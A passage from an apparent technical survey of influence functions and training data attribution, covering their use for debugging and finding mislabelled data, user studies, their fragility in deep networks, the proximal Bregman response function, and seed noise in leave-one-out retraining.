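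The cause was hard to identify from the model's weights, since 14 of its 127 features had larger weights than the one that marks a patient as a child. Koh and Liang then computed each training patient's influence on the prediction for a randomly chosen child whom the model had misclassified. The four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patients on the list. The three who had returned were harmful to the prediction, and the one who had not returned was helpful.

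This identified which records mattered but not which of their features did. To find those features, Koh and Liang used a variant of the formula that estimates the effect of altering an example. Changing *z* into *z̃* is the same as moving weight from *z* to *z̃*, so the estimate is the difference between their two influences. For small changes, it shows how much each feature of a training example contributes. In the four children's records, the feature that marks a patient as a child contributed heavily.

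The case shows that an analyst can use influence to trace an error to a handful of records among thousands. But the conditions were favourable, because the fault involved only four people and the query came from the group it affected. An analyst who had started with a misclassified adult might never have seen the children's records on the list.

The third application needs no query. Koh and Liang took 4,147 emails from the Enron collection, flipped the spam label on a random tenth, and trained a logistic regression on the altered data. They then simulated a person who checks emails in some order and corrects any wrong labels. Checking emails in order of self-influence repaired the data faster than checking those with the highest training loss first or checking at random. This held over 40 repetitions with different flipped labels.

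The logistic formula suggests why self-influence does better than training loss. When an example is its own query, the estimate becomes (1/*n*) × (1 − *p*)² × *xᵀH*⁻¹*x*. The factor (1 − *p*)² measures how badly the model fits the example, much as the training loss does. The factor *xᵀH*⁻¹*x* corresponds to leverage. An email with unusual words can therefore have a large effect on the model despite a modest loss, as (10, 5) did in the regression.

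### Outliers and relative influence

The same factors that help to find wrong labels can make influence a poor explanation of a single prediction. A badly fitted example with unusual features moves the parameters a long way, which affects the loss on many queries at once. *RelatIF* measured how often this happens by finding the most helpful training example for each of 10,000 test images. For a logistic regression on MNIST, only 2,704 different training images were the most helpful for any test image, and the model gave their labels an average probability of 0.17. For a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, there were 2,279 such images, and the average probability was 0.43.

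For example, a small neural network trained to classify surnames by language of origin correctly labelled "Vasyukov" as Russian. The most helpful training examples included Tokovoi, Nasikan and Bakai, all Russian names that the model misclassified as Japanese. They may well have raised the probability of "Russian" for many names, including Vasyukov, but they don't show which features of Vasyukov marked it as Russian.

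*RelatIF* proposes dividing an example's influence by the size of its effect on the whole model. In one version, the divisor is the length of the parameter change:

relative influence = *vᵀH*⁻¹*g* / (length of *H*⁻¹*g*)

The other version divides by the square root of the example's self-influence. For models that predict probabilities, this limits the overall change in loss rather than the change in parameters. The two versions differed little in the experiments.

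Ordinary influence depends on how far an example moves the parameters and on how closely that movement aligns with the direction that matters most for the query. Relative influence depends only on the alignment. Suppose an outlier moves the parameters by 10 units at 60° to that direction, while a typical example moves them by 1 unit exactly along it. The outlier has 5 times the influence of the typical example but half the relative influence, so the typical example ranks first by relative influence.

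With relative influence, about 8,600 different training images on MNIST and 8,300 on CIFAR-10 came first for at least one query, more than before. The model gave these images' labels an average probability above 0.9. The top examples for the name Vasyukov became Gasyukov, Tsayukov and other Russian names ending in "kov". When the CIFAR-10 model mistook a red truck for a car, the top examples included several red cars, which may explain the mistake. The method also differs from a search for similar pixels, since at most 6% of the top examples on CIFAR-10 were also among the query's nearest neighbours.

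*RelatIF* also tested the rankings by real removal. For each of 100 MNIST test images, the experiment removed the top-ranked training image and retrained the logistic regression with the same seed:

| How the removed image was chosen | Average change in the query's loss | Size of the parameter change | Combined change in loss over the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.0106 | 0.039 | 0.879 |
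| Relative influence, by parameter change | 0.0084 | 0.004 | 0.080 |
| Relative influence, by self-influence | 0.0086 | 0.004 | 0.068 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.0048 | 0.003 | 0.044 |

Removing the outliers changed the query's loss the most on average, so they were not simply errors in the estimate, though with standard errors of about 0.0025 the differences in that column are uncertain. The side effects differed more clearly. Images chosen by relative influence had about four fifths of the outliers' effect on the query but only about a tenth of their effect on the rest of the model.

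Relative influence finds the example that would affect the query most for a given amount of disturbance to the model. Unlike leave-one-out influence, its score doesn't estimate the effect of removing that example. Leave-one-out influence is more useful for cleaning a dataset, which requires seeing the outliers. Someone who wants to know why the model classified one name as Russian is likely to learn more from relative influence, which picks out the names ending in "kov".

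When examples are scored separately, the highest-ranked ones can be nearly identical. The six names listed for Vasyukov include both Tsayukov and Tzayukov, and both Tsarakov and Tzarakov. Schoenegger and Roth tried to reduce this repetition by choosing the examples as a set. Their method starts with the 100 highest-ranked examples and picks a few that are influential and also represent the others. They judged a set by how well a weighted mixture of its gradients could reproduce the query's gradient. By this measure, small sets chosen by their method did better than small sets taken from the top of the ranking.

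### Whether the examples help people

Examples that look more relevant don't necessarily help anyone understand a model. *RelatIF* included no user study but suggested that a large one was needed. In their survey, Poché and colleagues judged influential examples harder to interpret than similar ones, and thought it unclear how useful they are for establishing trustworthiness.

There is some evidence that influential examples carry information about a model's behaviour. In *FastIF* (2020), a second model, the simulator, learned to predict the answers of the model under study. When the original answer was correct, training the simulator further on the examples most helpful for that answer improved its predictions. But the simulator was also a machine-learning model, and it could learn patterns that a person reading the same examples might not notice.

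In *Effects of influence on user trust in predictive decision making* (2019), people who saw highly influential training examples trusted predictions more, but only when the model performed well. Greater trust is useful only when it is warranted, so a better test is whether people can tell a sound model from a defective one.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, ran such a test with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The participants judged dog-breed classifiers, some of which were sound and some of which relied on a planted signal unrelated to the breed. The researchers counted a model as defective if adding the signal to an image made it switch to a particular breed more than 85% of the time. They warned one randomly chosen group about possible false signals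 but did not warn the other. Participants saw influential training images, one of two other kinds of explanation, or only the predictions. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

Participants who saw influential images gave both sound and defective models a median rating of 3, with or without the warning. Without a warning, those who saw only predictions gave both kinds of model a median of 4. The influential images therefore made people more cautious, but equally cautious about sound and defective models. The only group to reject the defective model, with a median of 2, had received the warning and saw results from a method that tests a model's sensitivity to a concept chosen in advance.

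The study has some weaknesses as a test of influence. Adebayo and colleagues computed the scores on a simpler linear model trained to imitate the network, and its outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the network's. About a quarter of the participants were also unfamiliar with machine learning. But a separate analysis of X-ray classifiers shows a more general problem. If a model relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray, tagged images appear among the top-ranked training images when the query has a tag too. An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag has no reason to choose such a query. Koh and Liang found the four children by starting with a misclassified child, which is easier for someone who already knows that children are the problem.

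Experience with similar models did not solve the problem in a smaller study. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, asked nine graduate students in language processing and machine learning to find words that the researchers had planted in film reviews. The words, which were adjectives, first names or pronouns, indicated whether a review was positive in the training data but not in the test data. Each student looked at ten misclassified reviews for each of three kinds of explanation and could type in new reviews to test a guess:

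| Explanation shown | Planted words correctly identified | Average number of model runs | Average minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples ranked by relative influence | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Important words highlighted in the review | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Influential training examples with important words highlighted | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Most students gave up early when they had only the training examples. A review can be hundreds of words long, and its rank doesn't show which words mattered. Adding highlights to the same kind of examples produced the best result of the three. With only nine participants, the exact percentages are unreliable, but the gap between 3.7% and 47% is large, which suggests that the examples were useful once the students knew where to look. Koh and Liang had taken a similar second step when they checked which features of the children's records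 were responsible.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues made one discovery by reading influential examples themselves. They were studying a model that answers yes-or-no questions about a passage. When it made mistakes on questions such as "Is veterinary science the same as veterinary medicine?", they noticed that the influential examples had the same wording, such as "Is that basil the same as sweet basil?". To test whether the wording was the cause, they changed "the same as" to "different from" in the questions. This should have reversed every answer, but the model reversed only 23%. They could see the pattern because it was in the form of a short question. When they studied a hate-speech detector that made errors on African-American English, they could not identify the cause from the influential examples.

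People seem to get more from examples that resemble the case they are judging. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, had 26 people, most of them experienced with machine learning, think aloud while predicting incomes and classifying biographies with a model's help. Each participant saw feature-based explanations and example-based ones, which showed two similar training examples with the model's predictions and the true answers. With the similar examples, people and model together did better than either did alone. The feature explanations did not produce this gain and made people more likely to accept wrong predictions. Part of the benefit came from seeing the model fail on a similar case, which warned participants that it might be wrong again. A list of influential examples might not give that warning, because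 an influential example need not resemble the query.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people relied on a model more appropriately with example-based explanations than with feature-based ones. But the examples also made people worse at keeping to their own judgment when they should have, and according to the paper, even high-quality examples can be deceiving.

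In these experiments, researchers mostly chose which explanations people received. Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024), in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, instead studied what potential users would want by interviewing ten people who work with machine learning and surveying 31 model developers. They found that the main audience was developers, who wanted methods that gave stable results and let them follow their own hunches while debugging. Developers also generally preferred learning the effect of a group of training examples to learning the effect of a single one.

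## Neural networks: when the estimate and retraining disagree

Koh and Liang's one test on a neural network gave a correlation of 0.86 between the estimate and retraining, but the network had only 2,616 parameters. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) reports similar tests on networks with up to 25.5 million parameters, in which the estimate and retraining often disagreed. These tests mostly used the Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the examples. It is 1 if the estimate and retraining rank the examples identically and near 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

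### Depth, width and weight decay

Basu and colleagues began with networks trained on Iris, a dataset of flower measurements. These networks were small enough to compute the exact Hessian, which ruled out errors from approximating it. For a network with one hidden layer, the correlation between the estimate and retraining was 0.97 with *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 without it. Widening the layers of another network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers lowered it too. The loss also curved more sharply in the deeper networks. Where the curvature is sharp, the gradient changes quickly as the parameters move, so an estimate that extrapolates from the starting point soon becomes inaccurate.

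They then tested the kind of digit classifier that Koh and Liang had used. For the 100 training images with the highest scores, the estimates again agreed with retraining, as long as the network had weight decay. For 100 images with much lower scores, the agreement was far worse. Even among the top images, the correlation between the estimates and retraining ranged from 0.92 to 0.38 depending on the query. Koh and Liang had tested only the most influential images, for which the estimates now seem to be most accurate.

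For larger image networks, Basu and colleagues took the test image with the highest loss as the query and removed each of the 40 top-scoring training images in turn. The networks below run roughly from shallow to deep, and the numbers are Spearman correlations:

| Network | MNIST, with weight decay | MNIST, without | CIFAR-10, with weight decay | CIFAR-10, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
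| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

With weight decay, the correlation falls with depth on both datasets. Weight decay doesn't reliably improve the correlation, since three of the five networks did better without it on CIFAR-10. The individual correlations are also rough, because each comes from a single query and 40 images. Two unrelated rankings of 40 items typically have a correlation of about 0.16, positive or negative.

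The largest test used ResNet-50 and ImageNet's 1.2 million training photographs. For two randomly chosen queries, the correlations between the estimates and the retraining results were below 0.15. Basu and colleagues then gave the network the same amount of extra training without removing any photographs. One query's loss fell by 0.679 and the other's rose by 0.066. They concluded that changes of this size could hide the effect of removing one photograph, and suggested removing groups instead. So we can't tell from the ImageNet result whether the estimate was wrong or the retraining was too noisy to check it.

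*Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) re-examined the earlier experiments. According to Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues' summary in *Better Hessians Matter* (2025), part of the apparent fragility came from how the tests were designed, and weight decay alone was not enough to remove the fragility.

### Five sources of disagreement

You can't tell from a low correlation which step of the estimate went wrong. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) went from full retraining to the influence estimate through a series of calculations, changing one thing at a time. They did this for 20 randomly chosen training examples per model and measured how far each change moved the model's outputs on the training data.

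First, retraining from scratch begins at the initial parameters, while an influence function describes what happens near the trained ones. Bae and colleagues call this difference the *warm-start gap*. It is zero for a model with a single minimum, but a network with more parameters than examples usually has many minima.

Suppose a model has two parameters, *a* and *b*, that both start at 0. One training example has the target 1 and the prediction *a*, and another has the target 1 and the prediction *b*. Training on both with squared error takes *a* and *b* to 1. The first example's prediction doesn't depend on *b*, so training without the second example leaves *b* where it started, which is 0 when retraining from scratch and 1 when continuing from the finished model. For a query with the same input and target as the removed example, the LOO influence is therefore +1 by retraining from scratch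 and 0 by continued training. The influence function also gives 0, because the model fits the removed example perfectly, which makes that example's gradient zero.

The second change is damping, which adds a constant *λ* to the Hessian's diagonal. With *λ* = 0.001, damping changes the multiplier *H*⁻¹ only from 1 to 0.999 in a direction with a curvature of 1, but from 10,000 to 909 in a nearly flat direction with a curvature of 0.0001. Bae and colleagues point out that adding *λ* has the same effect as adding a penalty to the training loss for moving away from the current parameters. They call the resulting difference the *proximity gap*.

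The third is the *non-convergence gap*. It arises because researchers often stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, to save computation or avoid overfitting. Suppose someone fits the mean of 2, 4 and 12 by small steps and stops at 5, short of the true mean of 6. Removing the 2 and training to the end takes the prediction to 8, a rise of 3. But training to the end on all three numbers would have raised the prediction by 1, so removal accounts for only 2 of the 3. Bae and colleagues consider the extra training a nuisance, and argue that an estimate that excludes its effect is more useful than the result of retraining.

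The remaining two are ordinary approximation errors. *Linearisation error* arises because the formula assumes that the network's outputs change in proportion to changes in its parameters. *Solver error* arises because nobody can invert the Hessian of a large network exactly. Bae and colleagues used the stochastic estimation described earlier, with 5,000 or 10,000 steps and five repetitions for the neural networks. They also replaced the Hessian with the *Gauss-Newton Hessian*, which includes the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's outputs but omits the curvature of the network itself. For common losses, its curvature is never negative in any direction, so a little damping makes it invertible.

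The sizes of the five differences for some of their models were:

| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two medical datasets | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Fully connected network, pictures of clothing | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| AlexNet, MNIST | 13.403 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
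| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Small language model, Penn Treebank | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

The rows are not comparable with each other because the models produce different kinds of output. Within each neural network's row, the starting point, damping and unfinished training together account for nearly all of the disagreement. Linearisation and the solver make up only about 5% of the row's total even for the language model, a two-layer Transformer with by far the largest approximation errors. The proportions vary a good deal between networks. For AlexNet, almost all of the disagreement comes from the starting point, while for the language model, which trained for only ten passes through its data, unfinished training contributes the most.

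Bae and colleagues also varied the settings of a fully connected network trained on a tenth of MNIST. More weight decay reduced all five differences, which fits Basu and colleagues' results on Iris. Longer training reduced the non-convergence gap, and wider layers reduced the linearisation error. Stronger damping reduced the solver and linearisation errors but widened the proximity gap. Unlike Basu and colleagues, they found no strong relationship with depth.

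### The proximal Bregman response function

If most of the disagreement comes from differences in what is being computed, the estimate should match some other quantity. Bae and colleagues constructed one, the *proximal Bregman response function* (PBRF). It is defined by taking the trained model and making it fit one example worse, while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to their current values.

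Let *θₛ* be the parameters at which training stopped, whether or not they are at a minimum, and let *z* be the example to remove. The PBRF is the *θ* that minimises

(1/*n*) Σ *Dᵢ*(*θ*, *θₛ*) − (1/*n*) *L*(*z*, *θ*) + (*λ*/2) ‖*θ* − *θₛ*‖²

The first term is an average over all *n* training examples of how far the model's predictions have moved. The second rewards a higher loss on *z*, and the third is the damping penalty on moving the parameters. The distance *Dᵢ* is a *Bregman divergence*. If *ℓᵢ* is the loss on example *i* as a function of the model's output, *u* is the new output and *uₛ* the present one, then

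*Dᵢ* = *ℓᵢ*(*u*) − *ℓᵢ*(*uₛ*) − ∇*ℓᵢ*(*uₛ*) · (*u* − *uₛ*)

This is the amount by which the loss at the new output exceeds a straight-line extrapolation from the current output. For squared error, it is (*u* − *uₛ*)². For squared error and the usual classification loss, minimising it is equivalent to training the model on its own current predictions instead of the true labels. The trained model is then already at the minimum before *z* is removed, however early training stopped, so further training alone would not change it.

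In the simplest cases the PBRF agrees with real removal. For the mean of 2, 4 and 12, with training finished at 6, removing the 12 means minimising

(*θ* − 6)² − (*θ* − 12)²/3 + (*λ*/2)(*θ* − 6)²

Without damping, the minimum is at 3, the mean of 2 and 4. With *λ* = 4/3, the minimum is at 4.5, so damping has halved the change. As *λ* grows, the minimum approaches 6.

The result is different for the two-parameter model, which fits the second example perfectly. Raising the loss on that example requires changing the model's prediction for it, and the first term of the PBRF penalises that change exactly as much as the second term rewards it. Any damping, however small, therefore keeps *b* at 1, whereas a model trained without the example would have *b* = 0.

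The PBRF therefore describes how the finished model would change if it fit this example less closely and otherwise stayed as it is. Leave-one-out retraining shows what the model would have become if the example had never been in its data. A network may have learned a feature from an example early in training and later used it for thousands of others. Retraining without the example could prevent the network from learning the feature, but the PBRF preserves the feature because it holds the other predictions in place.

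Bae and colleagues compared the influence estimates with three ways of measuring the effect of removal on randomly chosen test images from MNIST. These are again Spearman correlations:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continued training | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
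| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The estimates had essentially no relationship with the results of retraining from scratch. This looks worse than Basu and colleagues' results, but the tests differed. Bae and colleagues removed random examples, most of which probably have tiny effects, while Basu and colleagues removed the examples with the highest scores. Basu and colleagues also measured the effect of removal by continuing training from the trained parameters. When they checked this against starting from scratch, they found similar correlations, which is hard to reconcile with the large warm-start gaps in Bae and colleagues' experiments.

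A further experiment supports the view that unfinished training distorts the comparison. Bae and colleagues continued training twice from the same parameters, once on the full data and once without the example, and measured the example's effect as the difference between the two results. This raised the correlation with the influence estimates from −0.14 to 0.53 on the tenth of MNIST and from 0.24 to 0.52 on the pictures of clothing. The correction is easy to justify because it separates the effect of the example from the effect of extra training. Much of the disagreement remains, however, since the PBRF reached correlations of 0.81 and 0.88 on the same data.

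### How long an estimate stays accurate

In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) identified five assumptions behind the formula that modern networks violate. They found that they could repair or work around all but one.

The assumption that the loss is convex is stronger than necessary. If the Hessian is invertible and the gradient at the trained parameters is zero, then slightly changing an example's weight produces a new point nearby where the gradient is again zero, and the usual formula approximates that point. But retraining is not guaranteed to end there.

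The Hessian may not have a usable inverse either. In their image network, the most negative curvature was about −5, while a typical weight-decay setting is about 0.0001, far too small to offset it. They therefore compute influence only in the directions with the largest curvature, positive or negative, and hold the parameters fixed in the others.

Two more assumptions concern the path of training. The standard formula leaves out the path. TracIn, a popular alternative, adds up products of gradients from checkpoints saved during training, but it treats each step's contribution as separate, even though changing one step changes the parameters at which every later step begins. Schioppa and colleagues derived the missing term that accounts for this effect, and later methods based on the whole training run develop the idea further.

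They could not repair one assumption, that a small change in an example's weight produces a proportionally small change in the final parameters. They proved an upper limit on how far apart two training runs can drift after such a change, and the limit grows exponentially with the sum of the learning rates over all steps. In their experiments, the runs did drift apart exponentially. If a difference between two runs doubled every 50 steps, it would be about a million times larger after 1,000 steps, and an estimate made at the start would be of little use for predicting the result.

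To see how this affects influence scores, they computed scores at a saved checkpoint, slightly reduced the weight of one training example, and continued training. They did this for 32 training examples and 16 queries at a time, and compared the scores with the actual changes in loss after each step. For BERT, a language model they were fine-tuning to classify film reviews, the correlation was high after a few steps but soon fell to around zero. For an image network, it started lower and declined steadily. The two runs in each comparison used the same batches and random numbers, so chance differences between runs can't explain the decline.

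Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence functions can predict the effect of a limited number of fine-tuning steps but not of full retraining, and that testing them against retraining is a mistake. This is compatible with the PBRF results, since the PBRF's penalties keep the model from changing much.

They also tried correcting individual mistakes, which needs only a few training steps. When a model misclassified a query, they took the 50 training examples that most supported the mistake, changed their labels to the correct answer for the query, and trained the model on them for up to 50 steps. For BERT, this corrected far more mistakes than relabelling random examples of the same class. For the image network, the success rate rose by only 2% on average. The method edits a model, but its success is weak evidence that the chosen examples had caused the mistake, because they compared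 it only with relabelling random examples. Relabelling 50 examples that merely resembled the query might have worked as well.

### More accurate inverses

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, found that a better solver improves attribution, even though solver error was only a small part of the gap between estimate and retraining in Bae and colleagues' analysis. They compared two ways of multiplying a gradient by the inverse Hessian. EKFAC, a common shortcut for large networks, treats each layer separately and makes further simplifying assumptions within each one. Their own method, ASTRA, starts from the EKFAC answer and corrects it over a few hundred steps of stochastic estimation.

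They tested ASTRA and EKFAC against real retraining on 100 random halves of the data, rather than removing one example at a time. They trained models on each half with several seeds and checked whether the summed scores of its examples predicted the average output on a query. ASTRA's rank correlation with the real outputs was around 0.5 in many settings, and often rose to 0.6 when they averaged the scores from several trained models. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, averaging gave a correlation of 0.6 with ASTRA and 0.25 with EKFAC.

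Part of the explanation is that an unfinished solver behaves like extra damping. Stopping stochastic estimation after *J* steps of size *α* is roughly the same as adding 1/(*αJ*) to *λ*. With a step size of 0.01 and 1,000 steps, the added damping is 0.1, a hundred times the 0.001 that Bae and colleagues used in most of their experiments. It mainly affects the directions where the loss is nearly flat, which are the slowest to converge. When Wang and colleagues kept only the high-curvature directions, the scores predicted retraining much less accurately. This is evidence against Schioppa and colleagues' proposed remedy for an unstable Hessian, which discards the flatter directions.

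The right amount of damping is therefore a compromise. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) reports that as *λ* increases, agreement with retraining often rises to a single peak and then falls. A very large *λ* outweighs the Hessian, and the score reduces to the plain similarity of two gradients. *Steering by Influence* (2026) uses this similarity as a baseline to measure what the curvature correction adds.

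Hong and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about accuracy using networks small enough to compute the full Hessian. They trained the networks on 8-by-8-pixel images of digits, with about 5,000 retrained models for each setting. The closer an approximation was to the true Hessian, the better the scores predicted retraining on random halves of the data, although the advantage shrank as training approached convergence. Replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton version accounted for 72% of the gap in predictive accuracy between the best and worst methods after ten passes through the data, but only 5% after 1,000 passes. Every method was also less accurate for deeper networks, in line with Basu and colleagues' findings. The networks were tiny, however, and the experiments used no damping, so the exact figures may not apply to larger models.

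These results weaken the claim that influence functions are unrelated to retraining. They don't directly contradict Bae and colleagues, who ran their solver for thousands of steps and measured how far the outputs moved, not how well the scores predicted retraining. Removing half of the data has a much larger effect than removing one example, and averaging over seeds reduces the noise, so a relationship that is invisible in a single removal can show up.

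### Whether this is still influence

Basu and colleagues treated disagreement with retraining as a failure of the estimate. Schioppa and colleagues agree that this disagreement rules out the traditional use, in which a high score means an example was responsible for a prediction. Bae and colleagues argue that the estimates are accurate for the PBRF. They add that most people who use influence functions want to find important or mislabelled examples, and don't need the exact result of retraining to do so.

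The high correlations with the PBRF support this reply less than they seem to, because Bae and colleagues built the PBRF by adopting the conditions under which the estimate is computed. The correlations show that the estimate approximates the PBRF well, but not that the PBRF is worth knowing. Showing that requires outside evidence, and Bae and colleagues provide some. They gave random labels to a tenth of the examples in a small version of MNIST and ranked all the examples by self-influence. When they computed self-influence with the PBRF, checking the top 20% found over 80% of the wrong labels, and influence functions did similarly well. But they compared these results only with checking at random, not with ranking examples by ordinary training loss, which also helps to find wrong labels.

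Much of the dispute depends on what the user wants to know. A local estimate suits a developer who plans to train a finished model a little more and needs to know how its current predictions depend on each other. It can also explain a prediction in a limited sense, by showing which training examples the model would fit worse if it had to change its answer. A novelist who wants to know whether a model could have produced a passage without training on a particular book is asking about a model trained without the book. A low score doesn't show that it could have, because in the two-parameter model an example scored zero even though the prediction would have been wrong without it.

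## Chance differences between training runs

Training a model repeatedly on the same data, without the novelist's book, can produce a different model each time. Training usually starts from random parameters and goes through the data in a random order. Setting the random seed fixes both, but small differences in how the hardware adds up numbers can remain. Any early difference changes the parameters that the next step starts from, so two runs can end with very different parameters. The difference between one run with the book and one without it therefore reflects both the book's effect and chance.

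Suppose removing an example raises the loss on a query by 0.01 on average, while the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference in loss between one run with the example and one without it then has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.1 ≈ 0.14, fourteen times the effect. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the difference has the wrong sign 47% of the time, making a helpful example look harmful. Averaging *n* runs of each kind reduces the standard error of the difference to 0.1 × √(2/*n*). With 800 runs of each kind, the standard error is 0.005, which puts the effect two standard errors from zero. An effect of 0.001 would need 80,000 runs of each kind to reach the same ratio.

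Pairing runs by seed can reduce the number of runs needed. The researcher trains with and without the example from the same starting parameters and in the same data order, then takes the difference within each pair. If the losses in a pair have a correlation of *ρ*, the 800 runs of each kind become 800 × (1 − *ρ*) pairs, or 80 pairs when *ρ* is 0.9 and eight when it is 0.99. The researcher has to keep later examples in their original places when removing one, because moving them all up would change almost every later batch. Pairing also helps less in long training runs, since Schioppa and colleagues found that the difference between two runs can grow exponentially after a small change in one example's weight.

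Averaging over seeds estimates a quantity called *expected LOO influence*:

expected LOO influence = (average loss on the query without the example) − (average loss on the query with it)

Both averages are over all the seeds that training might use. Pairing makes this quantity easier to estimate but doesn't change its value. The quantity describes the training procedure, and any single model from that procedure may respond differently.

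### Rankings that change with the seed

An early criticism came from Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, who measured how much LOO influence depends on arbitrary training choices. They trained small image networks to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and the handwritten letter A from B, with about 1,000 training images or fewer for each task. For each of 200 test images, they computed the influence of every training image by real retraining from the same starting parameters. They then changed one aspect of training, computed all the scores again, and compared the two rankings. The average Spearman correlations were close to zero:

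| What changed | Digits | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting parameters | 0.037 | 0.004 |
| Order of the data | 0.046 | 0.005 |
| Batch size | 0.116 | 0.016 |

For the letters, the top tenths of the two rankings shared only 10% to 13% of their images, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

Karthikeyan and Søgaard concluded that researchers should stop using LOO influence as the standard for judging other methods. They argued that an example's influence depends on the state of the model and on the other examples, so they proposed averaging scores over many models. To test this, they computed average scores from two separate sets of 20 models. For TracIn, the correlation between the two sets of averages was above 0.9 on both tasks. For LOO influence, it rose to only 0.13 on the digits and stayed at about zero on the letters.

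A stable score isn't necessarily correct, since a score that didn't depend on the model at all would never change with the seed. Real but very small effects would also produce the LOO result. The networks classified at least 95% of the images correctly, so removing one image in a thousand probably changed little. If two single-run scores have a correlation of 0.004, the usual formula for the reliability of an average predicts a correlation of only about 0.07 between averages of 20 runs. Reaching 0.9 would take more than 2,000 runs, so 20 were too few to distinguish a tiny effect from none.

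### Averaging over hundreds of seeds

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation and described leave-one-out influence as "not broken, just noisy". They treat each training run as a random draw from a distribution of possible models. Removing an example changes the distribution, and an attribution method should predict that change. A method can do this well and still fail to predict the result of a particular run.

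Their test used a small network that predicts the strength of concrete from its ingredients. They removed single training examples and retrained many times, choosing the seeds independently rather than in pairs. They also predicted the results by *unrolled differentiation*, which follows an example's effect through every step of training. For individual runs, the correlation between predicted and actual outputs on a query was near zero. For averages over runs, it rose with the number of seeds and approached 0.9 with several hundred. They needed that many runs because the averages differed only slightly from one removed example to another.

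The result shows that near-zero correlations from single runs don't prove that an estimate is wrong. But it comes from one query and a small network that takes little time to train.

*LoRIF* followed the same approach on a language model in the experiment with 2,550 training runs of GPT-2 small. LoRIF is an estimator, a version of influence functions that compresses each example's gradient to save storage. The 50 sequences to remove were picked at random before any scores were computed, which avoided the bias of testing only high-scoring examples. For each of the 50 seeds, the run on the full data and the 50 removal runs shared the same starting parameters and the same batches. Removing a sequence left its batch with seven sequences instead of eight and did not change the later batches.

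The experiment measured the effect of each removal on 487 queries, averaged it over the seeds, and did the same with the estimated scores. The mean Spearman correlation between measured effects and estimated scores was 0.40 for LoRIF and 0.36 for LoGRA, an earlier method that also compresses gradients. Bae and colleagues had found correlations near zero when they removed examples at random and retrained from scratch. The 0.40 is a clear improvement, although the models and the training differ, but it leaves most of the variation in the ranking unexplained. Some of the disagreement may be noise remaining after 50 pairs, and *LoRIF* doesn't report how closely the measured effects would agree with those from a second set of 50 seeds. The 95% confidence interval around 0.40, from 0.385 to 0.408, accounts for uncertainty from the choice of queries but not from the choice of sequences to remove.

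### Changes in spread

Removing an example can also change how much the results vary between runs. Suppose that with an example in the data, every run gives a loss of 0.5 on a query, and that without it, half the runs give 0 and half give 1. The average loss is 0.5 in both cases, so the expected LOO influence is zero, even though the training procedure depended on the example to produce the same result each time.

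Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore define *distributional influence* as any chosen measure of the difference between the results with and without an example. The difference in means gives expected LOO influence, apart from its sign. The change in variance is 0.25 in the case above. A third measure, the Wasserstein distance, is the typical distance results must move to turn one distribution into the other. Here every result moves by 0.5, so the distance is 0.5. The Wasserstein distance responds to changes in both the average and the spread.

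In a small regression task, removing the example with the largest Wasserstein distance made the predictions vary much more between runs but changed their average only modestly. Removing a different example changed the average the most. On MNIST, Mlodozeniec and colleagues used influence functions to pick images whose removal should reduce the variance with little change in the mean, and retraining without those images had that effect.

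They also ranked random subsets of the training data by their effects, measured through retraining. The top tenth by change in mean and the top tenth by change in variance shared 8% of their subsets for the concrete network and 11% for MNIST, about what chance would give. A ranking by average effect is therefore almost no help in identifying which data keep the results consistent. Changes in variance are also harder to estimate, and only unrolled differentiation estimated them well across the settings they tested.

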